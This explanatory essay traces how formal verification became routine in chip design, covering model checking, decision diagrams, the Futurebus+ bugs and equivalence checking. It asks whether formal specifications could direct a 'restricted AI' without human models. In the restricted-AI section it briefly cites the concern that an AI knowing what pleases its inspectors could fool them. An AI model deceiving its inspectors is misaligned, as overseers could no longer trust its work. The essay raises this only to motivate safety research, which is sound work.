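# Formal specification in hardware design verification: why it became routine, and whether the reasons carry over to restricted AI

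## How chips are designed and checked, and what a formal specification is

Formal verification of hardware means proving that a chip's design behaves as its designers require. It depends on a formal specification, a statement of the required behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a computer program can help prove that the design meets it. Researchers began writing such specifications for small circuits in the 1980s. Industry took a stronger interest after 1994, when users found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. Engineers now routinely prove some parts of a chip correct but rarely attempt it for others.

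This history matters for AI safety because some researchers would like to build advanced AI systems that know a great deal about one technical subject and nothing about people. A formal specification is one of the few ways to tell such a system what to do. Hardware engineers have the longest commercial experience of writing these specifications. How far their experience carries over to AI depends on why circuit specifications were easy to write and check.

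### From requirements to silicon

Chip design starts with architects writing down what the chip must do, mostly in English. For a processor, this description is very long. Louis-Emile Ploix's *Formal Verification for Processor Cores* puts Intel's manual for its x86 processors at 5,252 pages of prose with some pseudocode.

Designers then write the chip's source code, called RTL (register-transfer level). It defines how the chip's registers, which are small stores of bits, change at each clock tick. RTL looks like software, but all of its lines describe circuitry that runs at the same time. Ploix reduces any block of such circuitry to a tuple $(I, O, S, R, f_O, f_S)$. $I$, $O$ and $S$ are the numbers of bits of input, output and stored state, and $R$ is the state after a reset. The functions $f_O$ and $f_S$ compute the output and the next state, respectively, from the current input and state.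 So a block of RTL, unlike a bridge or a business process, is already a mathematical object before anyone tries to prove anything about it.

One of Ploix's slides shows a block that keeps a running total. It has a 32-bit input `new_i` for the next number, a one-bit input `has_new_i` that signals whether a number has arrived in this cycle, and a 32-bit register `sum_q` that holds the total. The register should change only when a number arrives, but the line that updates it, `else if (new_i) sum_q = sum_d;`, tests `new_i` instead of `has_new_i`. If `new_i` carries leftover bits in a cycle without a new number, the block adds them to the total. This is presumably a typo, and it does no harm on a slide, but designers make the same kind of error in real RTL.

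Synthesis tools translate the RTL into a netlist, a network of logic gates, and layout tools place the gates on the chip and route the wires between them. The manufacturer uses the layout to make a mask for each layer of the chip. Every distinct design needs its own full set of masks, which SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* compares to a group of stencils. The factory prints the layers and sends the first chips to the designers' laboratory.

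Errors can enter at each handover before the masks are made. Requirements may contradict each other or leave out a case, a designer may misread them, a synthesis tool may have a bug, or an engineer patching the netlist by hand late in the project may change behaviour that should have stayed the same. In a 2022 industry survey, Harry Foster, chief scientist for verification at the tool maker Siemens, found that design errors were the leading cause of functional flaws. He added that engineers and managers often complain about changing, incorrect or incomplete specifications. A design error is present in every copy of a chip, unlike a manufacturing defect, which spoils individual chips.

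### The price of a late correction

Estimates of an error's cost rise steeply the later it is found. Siemens (2012) gives the industry's rule of thumb as a tenfold increase at each project milestone. Electronic Design's *Missing Your Schedule Can Cost You Plenty* applies the same factor to an RTL bug that gets through verification and layout. *Chips with Confidence* (2016), a set of slides by Intel principal engineer John O'Leary, gives the steepest curve, which reaches a billion dollars, and cites the $475 million that Intel charged against its earnings for the Pentium bug.

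| Where the error comes to light | What the correction takes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | A new text, if nobody has built on the old one | Engineers' time |
| RTL | An edit and another round of tests | $1,000 (O'Leary) to $10,000 (Electronic Design) |
| After layout | New RTL, then synthesis, layout and their checks again | $1 million (Electronic Design) |
| First silicon | All of the above, new masks and months of delay | Up to about $40 million for the masks alone (SemiAnalysis) |
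| Chips on sale | A workaround in software, or replacement | Up to $1 billion (O'Leary) |

*The Cost of SoC Bugs*, which Ken Albin wrote at Oracle Labs, reports finding no public hardware studies that support the tenfold rule. The charts trace back to software projects of the late 1970s, when programmers still used punch cards. Albin still accepts the direction of the trend, and explains it without a fixed multiplier. An error is harder to isolate inside a larger assembly. The team that finds it must report it to the team that made it, which then issues a corrected version. The teams at each stage in between must accept the new version, update their tests and rerun them.

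The masks are the one step with a specific price. SemiAnalysis puts a set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for 90 to 45 nanometre manufacturing processes, above $1 million at 28 nanometres, above $10 million at 7 and nearly $40 million at 3. Prices fall as a process ages. A panellist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?* recalled that a 45-nanometre set cost over a million dollars when new and costs far less now.

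A maker pays for masks again whenever it needs a respin, which is another manufacturing round to correct a faulty chip. Design & Reuse's *Verification "escapes" leave bugs in silicon* explains that a hardware or software workaround sometimes avoids a respin, but where none exists a company may go through several in a row. According to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*, the first version of a chip rarely goes into production. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects reported first-silicon success, meaning a chip fit for production from its first manufacturing round. A method that finds errors before the masks are made can therefore save money overall even if it takes a lot of expensive engineering time.

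### Simulation

Engineers search for errors mostly by simulation. They write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the RTL cycle by cycle and compares the outputs with the right answers, which often come from a separate model of the chip in C++ or a similar language. Simulation works on very large designs, and when a test fails, engineers can look at every signal in the run. It also takes a lot of work. Simulation is the largest part of verification, which takes roughly half of project time according to the executive findings of Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), and up to 70% of total effort for some designs according to SemiAnalysis.

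Simulation cannot cover every case. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible pairs of operands, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A simulator that tried a billion pairs a second, much faster than real simulators run, would need about $10^{22}$ years. Even this multiplier is an easy case, because its output depends only on the current operands. Most blocks have memory, so their behaviour depends on the whole sequence of earlier inputs, and each added bit of storage doubles the number of possible states.

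Engineers therefore test a sample of inputs. They pick awkward values by hand (zero, the largest number, two requests in the same cycle), generate millions of random inputs, and measure which parts of the design the tests have exercised. The running-total block shows how even a huge sample can miss a fault. Suppose the testbench sets `new_i` to zero whenever no number arrives, which is a natural choice. Then the faulty line never causes an error, however long the test runs. A testbench that puts random bits on the idle wires exposes the fault almost at once.

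### Formal specifications and the ways to check them

For the same block, an engineer could write this line in the assertion language that comes with SystemVerilog, the usual language for RTL:

`!rst_i && !has_new_i |=> $stable(sum_o)`

It means that if a cycle brings neither a reset nor a new number, the output in the next cycle stays the same. A formal statement like this about a design's behaviour over time is called a property, or assertion. This one applies to every cycle of every possible run, including runs that nobody thought of. It is also very incomplete, because a block whose output is always zero satisfies it. The engineer therefore needs further properties to require that the total goes up by the right amount when a number arrives.

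Model checking is an automatic search that either proves a property for every reachable state of a finite-state design or returns a counterexample. For the running total, it would return a counterexample only a few cycles long. After the block is reset, `has_new_i` stays at 0 while `new_i` is 1, and the total changes from 0 to 1 although no number came in. The engineer gets a concrete run to examine, much as with a failed simulation, but doesn't have to guess the inputs that produce it.

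The designer might object that the neighbouring block always drives `new_i` to zero when it has nothing to send. This can be written as an assumption, a formal statement about what the design's surroundings may do, which the tool takes as true during the proof. *FVEval* (2024), a test of language models on hardware verification, describes a formal specification as a set of properties, which are either assumptions that constrain the inputs or assertions that define what the design must do. With the assumption in place, the model checker would prove the property, and the faulty line would do no harm as long as the neighbour really behaves this way. Somebody now has to make sure that it does. O'Leary says the work of describing a design's surroundings limits the uptake of formal methods.

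Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a design behave identically. For example, a tool can prove that the netlist of the running-total block computes the same next total as its RTL for every value of the register and the inputs. One version acts as the reference, or golden model, a trade term used in *A Verification Framework for Component-Based Modeling and Simulation Putting the pieces together* (2023). The engineer writes no properties, because the older version of the design is the specification. The drawback is that if the RTL contains the wrong condition, a matching netlist contains it too, and the check still succeeds.

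Theorem proving means building a machine-checked proof with human guidance, and it has no restriction to finite-state problems. O'Leary's example is a circuit that takes in three numbers and, three clock cycles later, puts out a result $R$. Its specification is one line of school arithmetic,

$$i(N^3(R)) = i(A) \cdot i(B) + i(C),$$

where $i$ reads a row of bits as an integer and $N^3$ means "three cycles later". Automatic tools struggle with the circuit as a whole, so Intel's engineers have them check each internal stage separately, and then use a theorem prover to show that the stages together yield the equation. The human guidance makes this the most laborious of the methods. In return, the statement at the top is one that anybody who knows arithmetic can read and agree with.

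### The right design and the right specification

All of these methods compare a design with a specification, which engineers call verification. Checking whether the specification describes what its author wanted is called validation, and none of these methods can do it. Chip makers also use "validation" for laboratory tests on finished silicon.

A comment on Ploix's slide describes the output of the running-total block as the sum of all values so far, but the 32-bit register returns to zero when the total reaches 4,294,967,296. One engineer could write a property that allows for this wrap-around, and the tool would prove it. Another could write a property that requires the true sum, and the tool would report a failure. The comment does not settle which property is right. Only the people who will use the block can decide that, and they may never have thought about it.

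*CktFormalizer* (2026) presents a system in which an AI agent turns English descriptions into circuits and can attempt proofs about them. The paper also notes that a completed proof establishes the property as stated, but not whether the property captures the English request. Foster's survey suggests that this gap matters in practice, since engineers often blame the specification itself. Writing requirements formally helps somewhat, because a tool can expose contradictions and the author has to decide cases that English would have left vague. But a person still has to judge whether the formula matches what was intended.

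### What "routine" can mean

Calling formal verification routine could mean that engineers use it on every chip, that they use it on certain blocks of most chips, or that some firms use it heavily while others do without. The answer differs by technique. O'Leary reported in 2016 that equivalence checking was widely used across the whole industry. He also reported that proofs about arithmetic circuits covered virtually all of Intel's processor and graphics designs, and he knew of similar work at AMD, IBM and Centaur, so the practice was standard for these blocks at a handful of firms with the specialists to do it. Model checking of properties was used more widely than these proofs but less widely than equivalence checking, to find bugs in individual blocks and the interfaces between them. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports formal property checking on 35%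 of designs in 2022.

### Restricted AI, and why hardware is a useful precedent

A restricted AI is an AI system that works in only one technical domain and contains no models of people or of itself. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a "behaviorist genie", an advanced AI that understands material objects and technology but does not model human minds, or possibly its own, in unlimited detail. Ramana Kumar and Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use "human models" for whatever a system has learned about human preferences, approval or thinking. They call for more safety research that avoids such models, partly because a system that doesn't know what pleases its inspectors is less likely to fool them. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes a similar system, an "Engineer AI" that would only design devices, such as computer programs,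 and whose proofs ordinary software would check. It does not quite meet the definition above, because it would also discuss requirements with its user, which seems to call for some model of the user.

A restricted AI cannot safely take orders in ordinary English, because working out what a person meant by a loose request requires knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant count clear formal specifications among the approaches that avoid human models. They also point out the difficulty of turning useful tasks into well-specified ones that make no reference to human wishes, which must be done by people or by systems that do not model people.

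Chip engineers have done work of this kind for decades. A model checker has no information about the customer, the market or the designer's intentions. It checks only whether the design as written satisfies the properties as written, and engineers rely on the result when they commit millions of dollars to a set of masks. They have also recorded fairly candidly where the approach failed or cost too much, and those records may be more instructive than the successes. O'Leary calls clear, abstract specifications "more valuable than gold" and says that Intel can write them for arithmetic. For most other functions, he adds, the intent of the design is still described in English text, tables, diagrams and pseudocode. Engineers specifying a multiplier can use the existing exact definition of multiplication, but someone has to invent a definition of correct behaviour for a power controller.

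## 1981 to 1993: circuits as finite-state machines, and the state explosion

A digital circuit runs on a clock. The gates settle between ticks, and at each tick all the registers take their new values together. If a separate timing check shows that the gates settle fast enough, an engineer can ignore voltages and delays and treat the circuit as a machine that steps from one state to the next.

Such a machine can be described as a transition system with three parts. $S$ is the set of states, one for each combination of register values. It is finite because the chip has a fixed number of registers. $S_0$ is the set of states the machine can start in, usually just the state after a reset. The transition relation $R$ contains every pair $(s, s')$ such that the circuit can go from $s$ to $s'$ in one tick. In the notation of Ploix's tuple, $R(s, s')$ holds when some input $i$ gives $s' = f_S(i,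 s)$. A program can derive all three parts from the design. Clarke, Grumberg and Long report in *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems* that researchers at first either extracted the states and transitions directly from the circuit or compiled them from a description in a Pascal-like language.

Software is harder to treat this way, because a program can usually request more memory. Take a short program that tries the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742, is false. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that questions of this kind are undecidable when memory is unlimited, meaning that no procedure can answer them for all programs. For a finite transition system, a program can always find the answer, if only by visiting states until there are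 no new ones. A laptop is also finite, strictly speaking, but it has too many states for this to help. Researchers conceived model checking for finite systems and later extended it to some with unbounded state, as Clarke and Lerda recount in *Model Checking*.

### Checking by search

Edmund Clarke and his student E. Allen Emerson published the idea in 1981. According to Clarke in *Model Checking*, Joseph Sifakis and his student J.P. Queille independently developed a similar technique in Grenoble at roughly the same time. Both pairs wrote their specifications in temporal logic, which philosophers had invented to study how arguments in natural language use time. Amir Pnueli had already applied it to programs with several parts running at once, but had to construct the proofs by hand. Clarke and Emerson argued in their 1981 paper that "proof construction is unnecessary in the case of finite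 state concurrent systems", a passage Clarke quotes in *The Birth of Model Checking*.

Most uses of the branching-time version of the logic need only a few operators. $AG\,p$ means that $p$ holds in every state the design can reach. $AF\,p$ means that every run eventually reaches a state where $p$ holds, and $EF\,p$ means that at least one run does.

To check $AG\,p$, the program computes the set of reachable states. It starts from $Q_0 = S_0$ and repeats

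$$Q_{k+1} = S_0 \cup \{\, s' : R(s, s') \text{ for some } s \in Q_k \,\}.$$

Each round adds the states that are one tick further away. The sets can only grow and $S$ is finite, so eventually a round adds nothing. The result is the smallest set $Q$ that the step maps to itself, called the least fixpoint, and it contains exactly the reachable states. If $p$ holds in all of them, the property is proved. Otherwise the program traces a path back from a bad state to the start and prints it as a counterexample. Clarke, Emerson and their colleague A.P. Sistla soon had an algorithm that handled the whole logic in time proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the state graph.

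### A two-requester arbiter

An arbiter decides which of several blocks may use a shared resource. Suppose that processors A and B share a memory bus. The arbiter has inputs $r_A$ and $r_B$ for their requests, registers $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the grants, and a turn bit $t$ that settles ties. A wins a tie when $t = 0$ and B wins when $t = 1$, and every tie flips the bit so that the loser wins next time:

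$$g_A' = r_A \wedge (\neg r_B \vee \neg t), \qquad g_B' = r_B \wedge (\neg r_A \vee t), \qquad t' = t \oplus (r_A \wedge r_B).$$

The prime marks a value after the tick, and $\oplus$ (exclusive or) is 1 when its two sides differ. The three registers give eight states, written here as $g_A g_B t$. The arbiter starts in 000. Mutual exclusion, the requirement that A and B never hold the bus together, is $AG\,\neg(g_A \wedge g_B)$, so the bad states are 110 and 111.

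Suppose the designer mistakenly writes $g_A' = r_A$, leaving out the second half of the rule. The next state depends only on the turn bit and the requests, so eight lines cover both versions.

| Turn bit | Requests (A, B) | Next state, correct design | Next state, faulty design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 010 | 010 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 001 | 001 |
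| 1 | 1, 0 | 101 | 101 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 011 | 011 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 010 | **110** |

In the correct design, one tick from 000 leads to 000, 100, 010 or 101. The next round adds 001 and 011, both reachable from 101, and the round after that adds nothing. The fixpoint has six states and includes neither bad state, so mutual exclusion holds for runs of any length.

For the faulty design, the search reaches state 110 in the second round. The counterexample has two steps. Both processors request in state 000 and A wins, then both request again in state 101 and both receive a grant. A simulation in which both processors request at the same time only once would miss the fault.

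Mutual exclusion also holds for an arbiter that never grants anything. The engineer could also require that every request by A lead to a grant, but the correct design fails this requirement because A can lose a tie, drop its request and never make another. Whether that counts as a bug depends on whether a processor is allowed to withdraw a request. If the engineer adds the assumption that a processor keeps requesting until it gets the bus, the design passes, and the wait is never longer than two ticks.

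Clarke and colleagues give a similar example, in which two processes share a critical region that only one may occupy at a time. Their model checker proved that the processes never occupy it together and that neither waits forever. It also refuted the property that they strictly alternate, by producing a run in which one process entered twice before the other entered at all. Clarke and colleagues took this to mean that strict alternation was unnecessary, and left the program as it was. A proof can fail because the property is too strict, and a person can tell this from the counterexample.

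### The state explosion

The arbiter fits in a small table because it has three bits of storage. A modest buffer of 32 64-bit words has 2,048 bits and so up to $2^{2048}$ states, about $3.2 \times 10^{616}$. Programs of the 1980s listed the reachable states one by one. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) put the limit of such programs in the published literature at $10^8$ reachable states, which a circuit with only 27 bits of storage can exceed.

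So finiteness made the question decidable but was of limited use in practice. Model checkers of the 1980s found previously unknown errors in several published circuits, all of them small. According to Clarke and colleagues, many researchers predicted that the method would never be practical for large circuits and protocols.

### Binary decision diagrams

Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) described a compact way to store a function of true-or-false variables. Such a function can also represent a set of states, those for which it is true. Bryant's structure, the ordered binary decision diagram, is a graph in which each test checks one variable and has one branch for 0 and one for 1. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends at the function's value, 0 or 1. To shrink the graph, the program merges identical subgraphs and removes any test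 whose two branches lead to the same place.

Bryant proved that for a fixed variable order, every function has exactly one fully reduced diagram. Two formulas are therefore equivalent exactly when their diagrams match, which is easy to check. Combining two diagrams with an operation such as "and" takes time at most roughly proportional to the product of their sizes.

The arbiter's six reachable states are those where $\neg(g_A \wedge g_B)$ holds. The diagram tests $g_A$, then $g_B$ if $g_A$ is 1, and does not test $t$. If every value of the 2,048-bit buffer is reachable, the diagram for its reachable states is a single vertex labelled 1. A diagram's size depends on the complexity of the rule that defines the set of states, and hardly at all on the number of states.

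The size of the graph also depends on the order of the variables, sometimes drastically. Bryant's example is $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6$, which is true when both variables in at least one pair are 1. Testing the two variables in each pair consecutively gives a graph with 8 vertices, while testing one variable from every pair before any of their partners gives 16. With $n$ pairs the counts are $2n+2$ and $2^{n+1}$, so for 32 pairs the first order needs 66 vertices and the second needs more than eight billion.

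Bryant explains the difference by imagining a processor that reads the variables one at a time. If partners arrive together, the processor only has to store whether some pair so far was complete and what the last value was. If all the partners arrive late, it has to store every early value, and the diagram needs a separate branch for each combination of those values. Finding the best order is intractable (coNP-complete), though in Bryant's experience a person who understood the problem could usually choose a good one.

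### Searching with sets

Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, used these diagrams for the transition relation as well. $R$ becomes a formula over two copies of the registers, one for before the tick and one for after. The search keeps its shape, but each round now handles a whole set of states in one operation:

$$Q_{k+1}(s') = S_0(s') \vee \exists s\, [\, Q_k(s) \wedge R(s, s') \,].$$

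"There exists" is easy to compute for a single bit $v$, because $\exists v\, f$ is true when $f$ is true with $v = 0$ or with $v = 1$. The search stops when two successive diagrams are the same. Other groups, including Coudert, Berthet and Madre, independently developed related methods. Burch and colleagues note that circuits suit the method particularly well. A circuit's state already consists of bits, whereas for other systems somebody has to choose how to encode the states as bits, and a poor choice wastes a lot of time.

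The paper is known for its claim of more than $10^{20}$ states. Its test case is a small pipeline, a circuit that works on several instructions at once. It reads two of four registers, combines them by exclusive or or by addition, and writes the result back. The main property for the exclusive-or version, when no stall occurs, is one line,

$$(X^3 R)_c = (X^2 R)_a \oplus (X^2 R)_b,$$

where $X^n R$ is the content of the registers $n$ ticks from now. The instruction entering the pipeline delivers its result to register $c$ after three ticks, using what registers $a$ and $b$ hold after two, when earlier instructions have finished. A second property requires the other registers to stay unchanged.

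With 12-bit registers, the pipeline had about $1.5 \times 10^{29}$ reachable states. An 8-bit version with exclusive-or as its only operation needed 42,000 vertices for its transition relation and about 22 minutes on a Sun workstation. More importantly, the diagram for the transition relation grew only in proportion to the register width, because the researchers had grouped the variables by bit position, and only the control bits and one carry bit pass from one position to the next. They warned that a multiplier or a shifter in the same pipeline would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable.

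### Why multiplication resisted

Bryant had already proved part of this in 1986. For any order of the inputs, at least one output bit of an $n$-bit multiplier needs a diagram with at least $2^{n/8}$ vertices. That bound is only 256 for a 64-bit multiplier, and he suspected the true minimum was far larger. In his experiments, no output needed more than 5,000 vertices for words of up to 8 bits, but above 10 bits some needed over 100,000.

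The lecture slides *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* cite Bryant's later proof, from 1991, that the middle bit of the product needs exponentially many vertices under every variable order. They also report that representing all the outputs of a 16-bit multiplier takes 40,563,945 vertices, and that this number grows by a factor of 2.86 with each additional bit. At that rate, a 64-bit multiplier would need more than $10^{29}$ vertices.

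So the automatic proofs failed on the kind of circuit that was easiest to specify. Chip makers were interested in a remedy before the Pentium bug. O'Leary reports that between 1990 and 1994 Intel and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium, funded work by Clarke and Bryant on other kinds of diagram and on checking whole numbers instead of single bits. Solver-based engines, which came later, do not build such diagrams.

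### The Futurebus+ cache protocol

In a computer with several processors, each processor keeps copies of recently used memory in its own cache. A cache coherence protocol is the set of rules that stops a processor from using an outdated copy after another has changed the data. Sweazey and Smith pointed out in *A Class of Compatible Cache Consistency Protocols* that a standard bus for boards from different vendors also needs a standard protocol. Futurebus+ was an IEEE standard for such a bus, and its designers had spent more than four years on the protocol but had checked it only informally.

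In *Verification of the Futurebus+ Cache Coherence Protocol* (1993), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues examined the protocol with SMV, the model checker McMillan had written for his doctorate. The standard described the protocol twice, once in readable English that did not cover every case and once in precise but hard-to-read rules about Boolean attributes. Most of the work went into turning these descriptions into a model and a set of properties.

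The model was heavily simplified. Each step represented a complete bus transaction, and a single cache line (the unit of memory that caches copy), with its data reduced to one bit, represented all of them. The researchers justified using one line by arguing that transactions on one line cannot affect another. Processors issued reads and writes at random, and delayed responses could take any length of time. This freedom only adds possible runs, so a proof that no bad state is reachable still covers the more orderly behaviour of real processors. The proofs did not cover parity errors or two commands for direct memory transfers, because the model omitted them. The largest version had three bus segments and eight processors.

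The specification was much shorter than the model. For each pair of caches it required

$$AG(\text{p1.writable} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{p2.readable}),$$

$$AG(\text{p1.readable} \wedge \text{p2.readable} \rightarrow \text{p1.data} = \text{p2.data}).$$

Another formula required caches to agree with memory whenever memory was up to date. Finally, $AG\,EF\,\text{p.readable}$ and its counterpart for writing required that it always remain possible for a cache to obtain access, which rules out a protocol that is safe only because it never provides data. These formulas define coherence but not how the protocol achieves it, so the researchers could write them without settling every detail of the standard.

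Clarke and colleagues describe two of the errors. In one, processor A holds the only copy of a line and B asks for a copy it can write to. A postpones giving up its copy, and memory meanwhile supplies the data to B. A still has the line marked as exclusive and writes to it, so the two copies differ. The fix was to make A downgrade its copy to "shared" when it postpones.

The other error is a deadlock that can occur when a bridge connects two buses. Two processors on different buses try to invalidate each other's copies of a cache line at the same time. The standard relies on an agent in the bridge to resolve the collision, but the agent finds the line busy and waits for a completed response. That response can't arrive, because the remaining transaction can't finish until the agent acts. A test would have to reproduce this exact timing to trigger the deadlock.

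The researchers believed this was the first time formal methods had found nontrivial errors in a proposed IEEE standard. The errors were in a document, so correcting them required no new masks. *Verifying the summit bus converter protocols with symbolic model checking* reports that SMV also located a known deadlock in Hewlett-Packard's Summit bus converter chips, checked the fix and found further defects that nobody had noticed. The models had 150 to 200 state variables and the checks took minutes. In *Parameterized Verification of the FLASH Cache Coherence Protocol by Compositional Model Checking*, McMillan later called cache coherence perhaps the earliest commercial application of model checking.

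Many realistic designs were still too large to check. Clarke and colleagues proposed verifying each part separately, under assumptions about its neighbours. They also wanted model checkers to have simpler interfaces, since the engineers who would have to use them often had no training in formal methods.

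## The 1990s: equivalence checking, with the design as its own specification

Clarke and colleagues had to write a model of the Futurebus+ protocol and a set of properties before they could run their model checker. In the 1990s, chip makers adopted equivalence checking, a formal method that spared them most of this work and addressed a problem created by logic synthesis.

A synthesis tool rearranges the logic described in the RTL to make the circuit smaller or faster, so the resulting netlist may look nothing like the RTL. Kunz's *State-of-the-Art in Equivalence Checking* lists tool bugs, manual patches and problems in passing the design from one tool to another as sources of error. Engineers used to look for such errors by simulating the netlist and comparing the results with those of the RTL, which was slow.

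In *Hardware Equivalence and Property Verification*, Jiang and Villa (2009) recommend checking the output of each synthesis step rather than verifying the synthesis tool itself, a process they argue would never end. The RTL serves as the specification for that check. It is exact and defines every output in every situation, and designers have to write it anyway, so nobody has to write a separate specification.

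### Pairing registers and joining outputs

The tool first pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist. It can match them by name where synthesis has kept the names, or an engineer can pair them by hand. Kunz also describes a way to pair registers by behaviour. In his example, one version has registers a to d and the other has e to h. The tool starts by assuming that all eight are equivalent, so it gives them the same present value. It then simulates one tick and separates those whose next values differ, which leaves the groups {a, b, f, h}, {c, e} and {d, g}. It simulates again, with equal values inside each group, and the first group splits into {a, h} and {b, f}. Every group now contains one register from each version.

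Next, the tool compares the logic between the registers. The running-total block from the first section, with its condition corrected, contains a suitable piece. Let $h$ be `has_new_i`, $q$ one stored bit of the total and $d$ the same bit of the new sum. The register should take $d$ when $h$ is 1 and keep $q$ otherwise, which makes this circuit a multiplexer. Suppose the RTL and the netlist compute the next bit as

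$$f = (h \wedge d) \vee (\neg h \wedge q), \qquad g = q \oplus (h \wedge (d \oplus q)).$$

The tool feeds the same $h$, $d$ and $q$ to both versions and joins their outputs with an exclusive-or gate, $e = f \oplus g$. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter, and Jiang and Villa credit it to a 1993 paper by Daniel Brand. The miter's output $e$ is 1 exactly when the versions' outputs differ. If $h = 0, both output $q$. If $h = 1$, then $f = d$ and $g = q \oplus d \oplus q = d$. So $e$ is always 0, and the versions are equivalent.

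Suppose an engineer patches the netlist by replacing the inner exclusive-or with an ordinary "or". When $h = 0$, the result is still $q$, but when $h = 1$, the result is wrong in one case.

| $d$ | $q$ | RTL | Netlist | Patched netlist | Miter output after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **1** |

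The tool reports $h = d = q = 1$ as a counterexample. For a whole design, it builds one such comparison for each output and each register's next value, and joins them with an "or" gate. It then checks only whether that gate can ever produce a 1.

This covers runs of any length, because if paired registers start with equal values after a reset, and equal values always lead to equal values one tick later, the two versions stay in agreement. The tool therefore doesn't have to search for the reachable states, which avoids the state explosion. A buffer with 2,048 bits of storage adds 2,048 comparisons to the miter instead of $2^{2048}$ states to a search. A wrong pairing of registers can cause a false alarm but not a false proof, because the comparison also tests the pairing.

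### Internal matching points

The question about the last gate is coNP-complete, as Jiang and Villa explain, so no known method is fast for every pair of circuits. Kunz explains why general-purpose solvers often fail on a miter. Redundant logic in an ordinary circuit tends to be local, and a solver can deal with it locally. When the two circuits are equivalent, however, the entire miter is redundant, because it always outputs 0.

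The remedy is to compare the two versions piece by piece. This works because one was synthesized from the other, and synthesis changes many details but usually leaves plenty of internal wires that carry the same value in both. Suppose, for example, that both versions of a 64-bit adder add from right to left, with $c_i$ as the carry into position $i$. The RTL computes the next carry as $(a_i \wedge b_i) \vee (a_i \wedge c_i) \vee (b_i \wedge c_i)$, and the netlist computes it as $(a_i \wedge b_i) \vee (c_i \wedge (a_i \oplus b_i))$. The last carry depends on all 128 input bits, so checking it by brute force would take $2^{128}$ cases. But if the tool has already proved that the versions agree on $c_i$, it can treat $c_i$ as a new input. It then needs only the eight combinations of $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ to prove that they agree on $c_{i+1}$. Checking all 64 positions this way takes 512 cases.

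To find matching wires, or cutpoints, the tool first simulates both versions on random inputs. If a wire in one version has the same value as a wire in the other on every input, the two become a candidate pair. According to Hu's *High-Level vs. RTL Combinational Equivalence*, a few hundred or a few thousand inputs are enough to suggest candidates. The tool then tries to prove each pair equal, working from the circuit's inputs towards its outputs.

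But treating a wire as a free input throws away information about it. Let $x$ stand for $b \wedge c \wedge d$, and suppose one version outputs $x$ and the other $b \wedge x$. These are the same function, since $x$ can be 1 only when $b$ is. A tool that has cut the circuit at $x$ will still test $b = 0$ and $x = 1$, and report a difference that can't occur. Hu calls this a false inequivalence, and much of the research went into avoiding it.

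Andreas Kuehlmann and Florian Krohm published an influential solution in *Equivalence Checking Using Cuts and Heaps* (1997). Their program represents both versions as one graph of simple gates and inverters, and merges parts that have the same structure. Starting at the inputs, it then builds small binary decision diagrams (graphs that represent Boolean functions) and merges any circuit nodes whose diagrams are identical. Merged nodes serve as new variables for the diagrams further along, so no diagram has to describe the whole circuit. The program builds diagrams from several overlapping cuts to avoid false inequivalences. Kunz points out that this requires many diagrams and may still miss the cut that would have worked.

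Merging also removes redundant gates. *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification* (Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues, 2002) reports that between 30% and 50% of the gates that tools first generate from industrial RTL are redundant. The program it describes alternated between decision diagrams and a satisfiability solver, which looks for values that make a formula true, and gave each more time and memory in every round. Solvers have since mostly replaced the diagrams, according to Armin Biere (2024), but the work is still done in the same order. *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping* (Biere, Fazekas and colleagues, 2024) describes the best current method as proving internal nodes equal from inputs to outputs, with simulation to narrow down the candidates.

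Kunz considered combinational checks feasible for a million gates or more, but listed multipliers as an open problem. Two multipliers that add up their intermediate results in different orders may have few internal values in common, so the tool has few places to cut. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) still treats arithmetic as a research topic and attributes part of the difficulty to chains of exclusive-or gates.

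### Moved registers and changed timing

All of this assumes that the registers can be paired. Designers often break that assumption by retiming a circuit to make it faster. *Transformation-Based Verification Using Generalized Retiming* (Kuehlmann and Baumgartner, 2001) defines retiming as relocating registers without changing the input-output behaviour. Suppose a circuit stores two bits in two registers and then combines them in an "and" gate. If the designer moves the gate in front of the registers, a single register can store the result. With the right reset value, the output is the same at every tick, but the original circuit has two registers and the retimed one has only one, so they can't be paired one to one.

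Sequential equivalence checking does not need the pairing. The tool runs both versions side by side on the same inputs and tries to prove that their outputs agree in every state the two can reach together. This is a model-checking problem of the form $AG(\text{out}_1 = \text{out}_2)$, so it is again subject to state explosion. Jiang and Villa note that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the versions differ only by retiming and rearranged logic. Theorists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than coNP-complete ones.

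In return, a sequential check takes account of which states can occur. For example, the arbiter from the previous section might have an output that signals a busy bus, computed as $g_A \vee g_B$ in one version and as $g_A \oplus g_B$ in the other. A combinational check reports a difference when both grants are 1. A sequential check finds that the arbiter never grants the bus to both processors at once, and proves the versions equivalent.

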